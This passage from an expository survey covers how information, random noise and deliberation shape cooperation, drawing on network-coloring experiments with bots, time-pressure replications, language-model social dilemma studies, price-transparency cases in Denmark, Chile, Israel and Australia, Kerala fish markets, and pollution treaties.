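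The effect of payoff information also depends on which payoffs players see. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs earned more together when they had more information about how their payoffs depended on each other, whereas in Huck and colleagues' contest, showing players a curve of possible payoffs lowered earnings. That curve showed what a player could gain if the partner didn't change action, so it drew attention to the advantage of competing. A curve showing what each player would earn if both chose the same action would have fallen steadily from 3.45 cents at an action of 0.1 to 0.5 cents at 6, and players who saw it might have cooperated sooner than players who saw no curve. Huck and colleagues didn't test this, so their experiment can't show whether the harm came from payoff information in general or from seeing only the payoffs to changing action alone.

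## Experiments with random noise and with less deliberation

The experiments with payoff curves and vague announcements changed what players knew, while others have changed how players decide, by adding random moves to a game or giving people less time to think. Either change can make a single choice worse for the person making it and still help the group.

### How a random move frees a stuck group

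Six people each choose red or blue. Ann and Ben are neighbours, and each has two other neighbours, who are connected to nobody else. The group earns a bonus once everyone's colour differs from their neighbours' colours. Suppose Ann and Ben are both red and the other four are blue, so the only clash is between Ann and Ben. If Ann switched to blue, she would clash with two neighbours instead of one, so she stays red. Ben stays red for the same reason, and the other four have no clash to fix. The group is stuck, though it would succeed if Ben and his two blue neighbours all swapped colours.

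Now one of Ben's friends switches to red at random. Ben, who is red, now clashes with two people and would clash with only one as blue, so he switches. His other friend, who is still blue, then switches to red, and the group has finished. The random move works only if Ben reacts before the first friend switches back.

In *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021) calculated that six players in this network get stuck 24% of the time if they start with random colours and always pick the colour with the fewest clashes. If each player has a 50% chance of being someone who sometimes picks at random, they get stuck about 0.4% of the time. If those people pick at random only when they have a clash themselves, the figure is 6%, because Ann or Ben must then make the random move. The group therefore benefits when players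 without a clash also experiment.

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested whether simple programs could supply such moves. They recruited 4,000 people online for 230 sessions of a larger version of the game, with 20 positions and three colours. Players saw only their neighbours' colours. They earned a bonus only if the group removed every clash within five minutes. The bonus was at most $3 and shrank as time passed.

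In most sessions, computer programs (bots) held three of the 20 positions without the people knowing. A bot reconsidered every 1.5 seconds and normally chose the colour least common among its neighbours. Some bots always did this, while others chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. The bots occupied the three best-connected positions, the three least-connected ones or random ones.

Of the 30 groups without bots, 20 finished in time, and the median time was 232 seconds. For the groups with bots, the table shows how many of 20 finished, with the median time in brackets, based on the paper's supplement. Groups that failed count as 300 seconds.

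| Share of random choices | Best-connected positions | Random positions | Least-connected positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 (171 s) | 9 (300 s) | 10 (267 s) |
| 10% | 17 (103 s) | 11 (269 s) | 13 (159 s) |
| 30% | 10 (298 s) | 10 (297 s) | 14 (71 s) |

Bots with 10% noise in the best-connected positions cut the median time by 55.6%. No other combination differed significantly from groups without bots (p = 0.015 for this one). If bots made no difference, at least one of nine such comparisons would have a p-value this low about 13% of the time, treating the comparisons as independent. Two further tests make chance a less likely explanation. A test of all the conditions together also found a difference, and the p-value fell to 0.005 after adjusting for the number of solutions each network had, which ranged from 6 to 13,824.

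Groups with the bots did as well as groups given part of the solution. In another 20 sessions, Shirado and Christakis fixed the colours of the three best-connected positions to match a known solution, and 18 groups finished, with a median time of 133 seconds. Finding such colours requires seeing the whole network, whereas a bot needs to see only its neighbours.

### Why more noise did not help

Without noise, well-connected bots reduced the number of clashes, but deadlocks (clashes that nobody could fix alone) lasted longer, and the people around the bots experimented less. With 30% noise, deadlocks were shorter, but the bots created new clashes, and even people with few connections became more erratic. Only the 10% noise level reduced both the number of clashes and the length of deadlocks, including between people who had no bot as a neighbour.

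Too much noise also makes it hard for everyone to be right at once. A bot that chooses at random 30% of the time changes colour at random in 20% of its decisions, since one random pick in three is the colour it already has. The chance that at least one of three bots does this in any 1.5 seconds is 49%, compared with 19% at 10% noise. A well-connected bot usually had six or more neighbours, so each random change could disturb many people.

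A bot at the edge disturbs fewer people, which may be why 30% noise looked better there. Those groups had the shortest median time of all, 71 seconds, but six of the 20 never finished, and the difference from groups without bots was not significant. The experiment supports putting slightly noisy bots at the centre, but it is too small to rule out a benefit from noisy bots at the edge.

Jones and colleagues' simulations suggest that no single level of noise suits every network. Among 50 simulated players with two neighbours each on average, the best mixture had many players who chose at random on rare occasions. With 20 neighbours each, players had enough information to choose well, and random choices mostly hindered them. With 500 players and two neighbours each, no amount of this kind of noise worked well. Players who never chose at random always had fewer clashes early on, so a group that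 judged noise by early results would abandon it too soon.

People may also dislike the players who help them. The noisier the bots were, the less satisfied participants were with their neighbours. But in a further test with 340 people, telling participants which neighbours were bots did not significantly slow groups down.

In the stag hunt, by contrast, rare mistakes tend to lead a population to the worse equilibrium. Gächter (2017), in *Occasional errors can benefit coordination*, points out that hunters have a safe option, and suggests testing bots in networks where people also gain from doing well locally. Such people might refuse a temporary clash. The colouring game also ended as soon as a group found a solution, so noise could help the group find one but had no chance to disrupt it afterwards. A group that has to maintain its solution would need the noise to stop.

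### When people see the wrong colours

Noise in what people see can be harmful even if noise in their actions is useful. Jones and Christakis (2024), in *Bringing Leaders of Network Sub-Groups Closer Together Does Not Facilitate Consensus*, asked 216 groups of 16 people to agree on red or blue. Half of each group earned $1.25 if everyone chose red and $0.75 if everyone chose blue, and the other half had the opposite payoffs. Nobody earned a bonus if the group failed to agree within five minutes. In some groups, each link that did not involve a designated leader had a 5% or 10% chance of showing a neighbour's colour wrongly, and these errors were redrawn every 15 seconds. Participants did not know about the errors.

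Of the 72 groups in each condition, 24 agreed with accurate information, 18 with 5% noise and 9 with 10% noise. The groups that agreed also took longer when there was noise. Many players were already willing to compromise, choosing their less preferred colour more than 10% of the time when only one neighbour had chosen it. Jones and Christakis infer that these groups had little deadlock for noise to break by tricking stubborn players into compromising. Their experiment differs from the one with bots in both the game and the kind of noise, so it can't show which difference matters more.

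Imitating people isn't enough to make a bot helpful. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review, describes bots trained on human behaviour that adapted slowly in a group-formation game. Groups that combined people and these bots did worse than groups of only people or only bots.

### Seeing more of the network

*An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks* (Kearns, Suri and Montfort, 2006) reports earlier colouring experiments that varied how much players could see. Groups of 38 students played on six kinds of network and solved 31 of the 38 games within five minutes. Players saw only their neighbours' colours in some games, their neighbours' colours and numbers of links in others, and every colour in the network in the rest.

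Four of the networks were rings, three of them with extra links. Each needed only two colours, so it had only two solutions, each the reverse of the other. Players who saw only their neighbours often moved towards one solution and then back towards the other. Players who saw the whole ring could tell which solution was closer and quickly settled on it.

The other two networks had a few members with very many links, and needed three or four colours. On these networks, all four games in which players saw the whole network failed, while six of the eight with a narrower view succeeded. The players who saw everything may have been overwhelmed or watched distant parts of the network instead of their own neighbours.

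Limited attention is the more likely cause of the harm, though 12 games are not many. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, information did not create a temptation to cheat here. In one of the two sessions, every player earned the same $5 if the group succeeded, and when payoffs are identical, seeing more can't, in theory, make the players' best equilibrium worse. Seeing less does not always help groups coordinate, however. *Does communication help people coordinate?* found that when 20 people in a network had to agree on one choice, messages that could reach everyone made success more likely, but messages limited to neighbours did not.

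The students also added noise themselves. Across the 38 games, they deliberately created a clash 181 times when they had none, and many said they were trying to get the group out of a dead end. Slightly noisy bots make the same kind of move, but more often.

### Deciding quickly

If people's first impulse is to cooperate and reflection makes them selfish, groups might do better when their members think less. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued this in 2012. In their experiment, four anonymous people each decided how much to put into a common project. Those who had to decide quickly gave more than those who had to wait. In such a game, the experimenter typically doubles the contributions and splits them equally, so someone who gives $1 gets back only 50 cents, but the group gains $1. Hurrying people would therefore make the group richer if it leads them to give more.

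The original comparison left out people who missed the time limit or did not wait long enough. This can bias the result because people who manage to decide quickly may differ from those who don't. Suppose half of all people decide fast and give 60% of their money, and the other half decide slowly and give 40%, whatever the rules are. If the slow half miss the time limit and the analysis drops them, the hurried group gives 60% on average. If everyone in the other group waits as instructed, that group gives 50%, so a 10-point gap appears even though time pressure changed nobody's decision.

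The *Registered Replication Report* (2017), proposed by Samantha Bouwmeester and Peter Verkoeijen, combined 21 separate replications with designs fixed in advance. Among participants who kept to the time rules, those who were hurried gave 10.37 percentage points more, compared with 15.31 in the original study. When the analysis included everyone, time pressure had little or no effect (Medical Xpress, 2017). The report concludes that both results are consistent with a selection effect and no causal effect of time pressure on cooperation. The analysis of all participants is the strongest test of the claim, because random assignment makes the two groups comparable only if nobody is dropped afterwards.

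Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, disagree about whether intuition raises cooperation. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* (Costa, Arantes and Keating, 2022) summarises them. An early one found that intuition raises cooperation when defecting always pays more, but not when cooperating might pay, as it can in a repeated game. A later one found that the effect came from experiments that openly asked people to rely on their emotions. A reply to it excluded those experiments and still found a positive effect in one-shot games. Asking people to follow their feelings may also suggest that a generous answer is expected, so those experiments are weak evidence about the effect of thinking less.

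Costa and colleagues had 112 students, nearly all in psychology, play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. They report that quick decisions seemed to favour cooperation in the first 50 rounds. They also cite work in which cooperating was faster than defecting when the other players were cooperative, and slower when they weren't. A fast decision may therefore reflect what a person expects of the others more than a natural impulse, so time pressure remains a doubtful way to make groups cooperate.

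### Language models that reason before choosing

Language models allow a cleaner test because an experimenter can sometimes turn off a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it works through before answering. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models from four companies with and without reasoning, running each model 100 times on each game. In its public goods game, four players each keep 100 points or give them to a project that doubles the total and shares it equally among all four. The table gives cooperation rates, first without reasoning and then with it.

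| Models compared | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 96%, 20% | 95%, 16% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100%, 2% | 96%, 3% |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 23%, 0% | 3%, 0% |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 99%, 93% | 100%, 96% |

Each of these games involves a single choice, and keeping the points is the best reply whatever the others do, so the reasoning models mostly chose the option that game theory recommends. Each model ends up with 200 points if all four give, but only 100 if all four keep their points.

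Groups of four also played a ten-round version, in which they knew the result of the previous round but not how long the game would last. Groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 models earned 740. In groups with two of each, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by giving less often. In these mixed groups, GPT-4o started by cooperating 95% of the time and o1 20%. GPT-4o then cooperated less and o1 more, and the groups' cooperation rate ended below 50%.

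Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a longer game with seven copies of the same model over 15 rounds. In every round, each copy could contribute up to 20 tokens and could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. Each copy would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff per round |
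|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini (reasoning), low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini (reasoning), medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini (reasoning), high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |

All four models without reasoning contributed more than any reasoning model. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if thinking simply made models more selfish. Its payoff also fell as it reasoned more, to less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed. This is probably because of punishment. Each token spent on punishing destroys three of the target's, and o3-mini's ratio of punishments to rewards was highest at high effort. The high-effort figures are uncertain because they come from only one run.

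### Less reasoning or different training

The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 can't separate the two explanations, because the models differ in training as well as in time to reason. Li and Shirado also tested deliberation within a single model by having GPT-4o write out its reasoning before choosing in the public goods game. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again had a similar effect. Deliberation therefore lowered cooperation in a model whose training had not changed. In one example, GPT-4o's last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although the instructions did not give it a selfish goal.

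Turning on thinking makes little difference for other models. Extended thinking reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation by only 6 percentage points in the public goods game. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven companies. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3, 0, 5 and 1), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. Cooperation varied far more between models, from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso found that the company that made a model explains more of the variation than the model's reasoning ability, size or generation.

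Training could produce such differences by teaching models different aims, which show most clearly in the last round. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine but never in round ten, as a player building a reputation would. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round.

Cooperation also depends heavily on the instructions. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, where it chose once between options described as giving points to a partner or keeping them. It cooperated 8.3% of the time in Affonso's, where the options had arbitrary letters and the instructions announced ten rounds. A cooperation rate measured in one of these settings may be of little use for predicting how the model would act in the other.

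*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested three newer reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, in a harmony game, where cooperating is the best choice whatever the partner does. All three cooperated every time. The models without reasoning did not, and some of their choices showed that they had misunderstood the game, so less deliberation only adds mistakes in a game like this. In the main experiment, the reasoning models also responded more strongly to how their partner played.

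The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round after each one. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the models could see more past rounds. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw two past rounds and 20.6% when it saw 80. An early defection stayed visible and led to more defections. With no history, models tended to defect, so a short memory worked best. Cooperation often fell less when the models chose without writing out their reasoning.

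Liu and colleagues then took Mistral-7B, a small model whose cooperation had fallen in all four games, and trained it on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, all from the public goods game. With 80 rounds in view, the retrained model's cooperation rate was 15 to 79 percentage points higher, depending on the game, and it rose even in the three games the model had not trained on. Liu and colleagues had selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of its reasoning. The retrained model still reasoned before each choice, which suggests that groups of such models can cooperate more without thinking less.

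## Evidence from markets and treaties

Economists can't run the same real-world market with and without a piece of information, so they compare places where a government or a new technology suddenly changed what people knew with places where nothing changed. This method suits markets, where prices are easy to record, but works poorly for treaties, because there are few of them and each has many causes.

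### When published prices help sellers

In 1993 the Danish competition authority tried to make ready-mixed concrete cheaper by publishing the prices customers actually paid. Producers had list prices but gave each customer a confidential discount, averaging 25–31%. The authority expected builders to bargain harder if they could see what others paid. It collected invoices from 18 plants in three regions and printed each plant's prices in its newsletter.

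Within a year, the prices of the two grades of concrete the newsletter tracked rose by 15–20%, while general inflation was 1–2%. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) argue in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that the newsletter ended the secrecy that had kept the sellers competing. A firm that quietly undercut a rival could now expect the rival to read about it a few months later, and sellers can sustain high prices more easily when they can detect cheating.

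The timing in Aarhus, Denmark's second-largest city, supports this. The newsletter published January's prices on 8 April 1994 and April's on 5 July. Between April and July, four plants serving the city raised their prices by 20–25%, and prices then settled at the new level. The plants' prices initially differed from their average by up to 30%, but ended within about 2–4% of it. The two largest producers, whose plants are 2 kilometres apart, raised their prices almost in step.

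Neither higher costs nor a building boom seems to explain the rise. Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement became cheaper. Concrete production grew by almost 20% in 1994, but in 1987 the plants had produced over 50% more than in 1994 while using only about 41% of their capacity.

The study's weakness is its lack of a comparison. Albaek and colleagues had no prices from regions without publication and none from before January 1994, because the authority refused to release its older data. The building industry had just been through a deep recession, so sellers may have been giving unusually large discounts that would have shrunk anyway. Prices did rise much less in the other two regions, where publication should have mattered less. The sample included only half of Copenhagen's plants, and the plants in northern Jutland were so far apart that each may have had a local monopoly. The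 authority stopped publishing the prices in 1996.

Chile's petrol market offers a better comparison. From March 2012, the government required petrol stations to post their prices on a public website and update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. Stations around Santiago went first, and the rest of the country joined in stages until July. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco 2019) uses this staggered start to compare stations already on the website with stations that had yet to join. Subtracting the change in the second group from the change in the first removes the effect of anything that affected the whole country at once, such as a rise in the price of oil.

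Using data from six cities, Luco found that the website raised stations' margins by about 6.5 pesos a litre, or 9%. The margin is the pump price minus the wholesale price and tax. A driver who bought 50 litres a week would have paid about 17,000 pesos (roughly $30) more a year. The average station's profit rose by about $27,000 in 2013.

Drivers could recover some of this by using the website. Always choosing the cheapest station within 1 kilometre, instead of a random one, saved about $8 a year, and doing so within 5 kilometres saved about $38. Data from a smartphone app showed that once drivers searched enough, margins fell as searching increased. Drivers in richer areas searched more. Margins rose by around 12% in the areas with the lowest incomes and fell by 4% in those with the highest.

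The comparison group disappeared after five months, when the last regions joined. Even so, the estimate is 8.9% if Luco excludes data after August 2012, and between 8% and 11% if any one city is left out. A more serious problem is that the stations in the data joined in only four groups, which is few for a statistical test, though Luco used methods designed for small numbers. The evidence on searching is weaker than the evidence on margins, because people choose whether to search and the app's data don't show whether a user is a driver or a station manager checking on rivals.

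In both countries, publishing prices seems to have helped the sellers cooperate at their customers' expense. The policy looks successful if one counts only the sellers' payoffs. Most of what the customers lost went to the sellers, so the combined payoff of buyers and sellers fell by much less than the customers' loss.

Sellers can also benefit from uncertainty. A later Chilean policy limited how much wholesale petrol prices could change from week to week. Lemus and Luco (2020), in *Price Leadership and Uncertainty about Future Costs*, found that stations' margins then fell, especially where stations tended to follow a price leader. They explain this with a repeated game in which sellers find it harder to keep prices high when they are more certain of their future costs. Chile's petrol sellers thus seem to have gained from knowing more about each other's prices but less about their own future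 costs.

### When published prices help buyers

After protests over the cost of living, Israel passed a law that required supermarket chains to post the price of every item in their shops online from May 2015. Ater and Rigbi (2023), in *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising*, found that prices and the differences between them fell. In a 2019 version of the paper, they put the fall in prices at 4–5% relative to four comparison groups:

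- the same products in the chains' online shops, whose prices were already public;
- products whose prices the Israeli Consumer Council already checked regularly;
- the same products in drugstores, which the law did not cover;
- the same products in small grocery shops, which it did not cover either.

Each comparison group has flaws. For example, a small grocer near a supermarket might cut prices when the supermarket does, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it was. But all four comparisons gave similar results. The change in data source is also a concern, because the prices from before the law came from a survey firm that visited the shops, while the later ones came from a price-comparison website.

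Israeli shoppers hardly used the price-comparison websites, but the law made it easy for the media to compare supermarkets, and discount chains quoted these comparisons in their advertisements. The information therefore reached shoppers who weren't looking for it, whereas drivers in Chile had to look up prices to benefit. The number of products may also matter, since supermarkets would have to coordinate thousands of prices and petrol stations only a few.

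Road signs also inform buyers without effort on their part. *Price Uncertainty and Market Power in Retail Gasoline* describes an Italian highway where drivers knew no prices in advance until a sign began listing those at the next four stations. Luco cites a study by Rossi and Chintagunta in which such signs lowered margins by 20%.

The effect of disclosure can also change over time. In Perth, Australia, petrol stations had to report the next day's prices to the authorities. According to research by Byrne and de Roos that Luco cites, the stations took twelve years to learn to coordinate their prices through this system. A study of the first few years would have missed the harm, so the fall in Israeli prices might not last.

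### What sellers share with each other

A cartel may want its members to know less about each other, as the bidding ring did when it kept its winners' bids secret. There is little other evidence because cartels try not to leave any. The Danish concrete producers' trade association said that its members did not share selling prices through it. Albaek and colleagues suggest that they couldn't have done so reliably, since a firm that gives secret discounts also has a reason to lie about them. If so, the authority's invoices gave the sellers reliable price information that they could not have produced themselves.

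In Melbourne, one of five large petrol retailers lost access to price data that all five had shared. They had subscribed to Informed Sources, a service that showed them the prices at one another's stations every 15 or 30 minutes. Customers couldn't see the data. In 2014 the Australian competition regulator alleged that the service made it easier to coordinate prices. Under a settlement, Coles left the service in April 2016. The other four continued to share their prices, and the service sent people to check the prices at most Coles stations once a day.

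The regulator expected more competition, but margins rose by about 50%, according to *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025). In their 2023 working paper, the increase is 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its rivals. They argue that Coles could no longer react quickly to its rivals, so its prices became a commitment that the rivals could safely follow.

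Their model has two stations at opposite ends of a road. Suppose each has a margin of 8 cents a litre when they set prices at the same time. If one has to set its price first and the other can respond, the first chooses a margin of 12 cents because it knows the other will raise its price too. The second chooses 10 cents and takes 62.5% of the customers. For every litre sold on the road, the first station earns 4.5 cents instead of 4, and the second earns 6.25. When firms choose prices, both gain and the one that sees the other's choice gains more, unlike in the earlier example, where two firms chose how much to produce and the one that could see the other's choice was worse off as a result.

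The data match this pattern. Coles's market share fell by a third and its profit rose by only 4%, while its rivals' profits rose by 38–77%. But this is a single event in one city. Byrne and colleagues disclose that two of them had worked for the regulator on the case and a third for 7-Eleven, one of the retailers.

### Mobile phones and fish markets in Kerala

Information can also help sellers spread out to where buyers need them. Fishermen on the coast of Kerala, in southern India, used to sell their sardines on the beach nearest to where they fished, because they couldn't find out prices elsewhere while at sea. On 14 January 1997, eleven fishermen at Badagara found no buyers and threw away their catch, while 27 buyers at two beaches within 15 kilometres couldn't get enough fish.

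Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, surveyed 300 fishing units at 15 beaches every week for almost five years. During this time, mobile phone service reached the three regions of the coast one after another, in January 1997, July 1998 and May 2000. The table shows how much prices differed between the five beaches in each region, measured as the standard deviation divided by the average price.

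| | No phones | Phones in first region | Phones in first two regions | Phones in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First region | 68% | 14% | 8% | 7% |
| Second region | 62% | 55% | 12% | 8% |
| Third region | 69% | 57% | 54% | 14% |

In each region, the differences shrank sharply when phones arrived and had changed much less before that. The share of fishermen who couldn't sell their catch on an average day fell from 5–8% to zero. Fishermen had sold only at their local beach, but about a third went elsewhere once phones arrived. Fishermen's profits rose by 8% on average, and consumers paid 4% less.

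This differs from a stag hunt because each fisherman wants to land where the others don't. A fisherman who leaves a crowded beach for a better price also helps the fishermen who stay and the buyers at the other beach. The fishermen already there get a lower price that day, but they can leave too when their own beach is crowded. Fishermen without phones also gained, because they no longer had days with unsold fish.

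The companies chose the order of the roll-out by the size of each region's main city, so it wasn't random. Jensen can't rule out that something else changed in each region just as the phones arrived, but three such coincidences are unlikely. Neither the size of catches nor the number of boats changed with the arrival of phones. It is less certain that price information alone explains the result, because fishermen also used their phones to call several buyers and agree on a sale while still at sea.

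Srinivasan and Burrell (2015), in *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, returned to the area in 2012 and conducted 80 interviews. They found no reason to reject Jensen's main result, but they consider northern Kerala a special case. Cooperatives and government-run societies had invested in fishing equipment and organised auctions, which weakened buyers' hold over fishers. Where fishers must sell to a buyer in return for a loan, knowing about a better price elsewhere is of little use. They also found that only some people in the trade relied on phones for price information, while many more valued them for keeping up business relationships and getting help in emergencies. Price-information services have spread to other countries partly because of Jensen's study, and these findings are a reason to expect less from them.

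### Treaties signed before the facts were clear

Some models predict that countries agree more readily under uncertainty. Kolstad, in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, describes the literature as divided. Young argued in 1994 that uncertainty favours cooperation, and Helm reached the same conclusion with a two-country model. Iida used another simple example to argue that uncertainty about how the world works hinders cooperation.

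Helm (1998), in *International-Cooperation Behind the Veil of Uncertainty*, applied the idea to the first Sulphur Protocol, the 1985 treaty against acid rain in Europe. The negotiators had only a rough idea of the costs and benefits of reducing pollution. Every country that signed promised the same 30% cut in sulphur emissions. Countries might accept a simple rule like this if they can't tell who would do better under another one. Helm's model illustrates this explanation but doesn't test it.

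Britain refused to sign the first sulphur protocol, although the science was uncertain for it too. The wind carried much of its sulphur to other countries, so it had reason to expect cuts to cost it more than it gained, whatever the exact damage. Britain did sign the second protocol, in 1994, which used better estimates of how much acid the soil and lakes in each area could absorb and set a different target for each country. Better science may have helped, but British power stations were also switching from coal to gas by then, which made the cuts cheaper.

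Canada and the United States had a similar dispute over acid rain in the 1980s. *United States-Canadian Negotiations for Acid Rain Controls* (Young and Golich 1993) lists the uneven distribution of the effects and scientific or economic uncertainty among the factors that shaped it. More of the pollution blew north than south, and the Reagan administration answered Canadian demands by calling for more research. Uncertainty gave the United States, which expected to pay for the cuts, a reason to wait. The two countries signed an agreement in 1991, a year after Congress passed a law to cut American emissions.

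The treaty to protect the ozone layer fits both views. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, when scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole over Antarctica. They agreed to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals under suspicion, which shows that countries can act without firm science. By 1990, after the evidence against CFCs had become much stronger, they agreed to stop using them altogether. But the chemical industry was developing substitutes during the same years, the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 richer countries also agreed to help poorer ones pay.

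None of these cases is a good test of the veil of uncertainty, because the main countries already had a fair idea of where they stood. In the acid rain disputes, it was known which countries exported pollution and which imported it. Every country stood to lose from a thinner ozone layer, so learning how serious the damage was gave them little new to disagree about. The ozone treaty is therefore consistent with Finus and Pintassilgo's result for a benefit that all countries share, but one treaty with so many other causes can't confirm it. The cases also provide little evidence for or against the results of the climate threshold experiments, because none of these treaties aimed to avoid a single tipping point.
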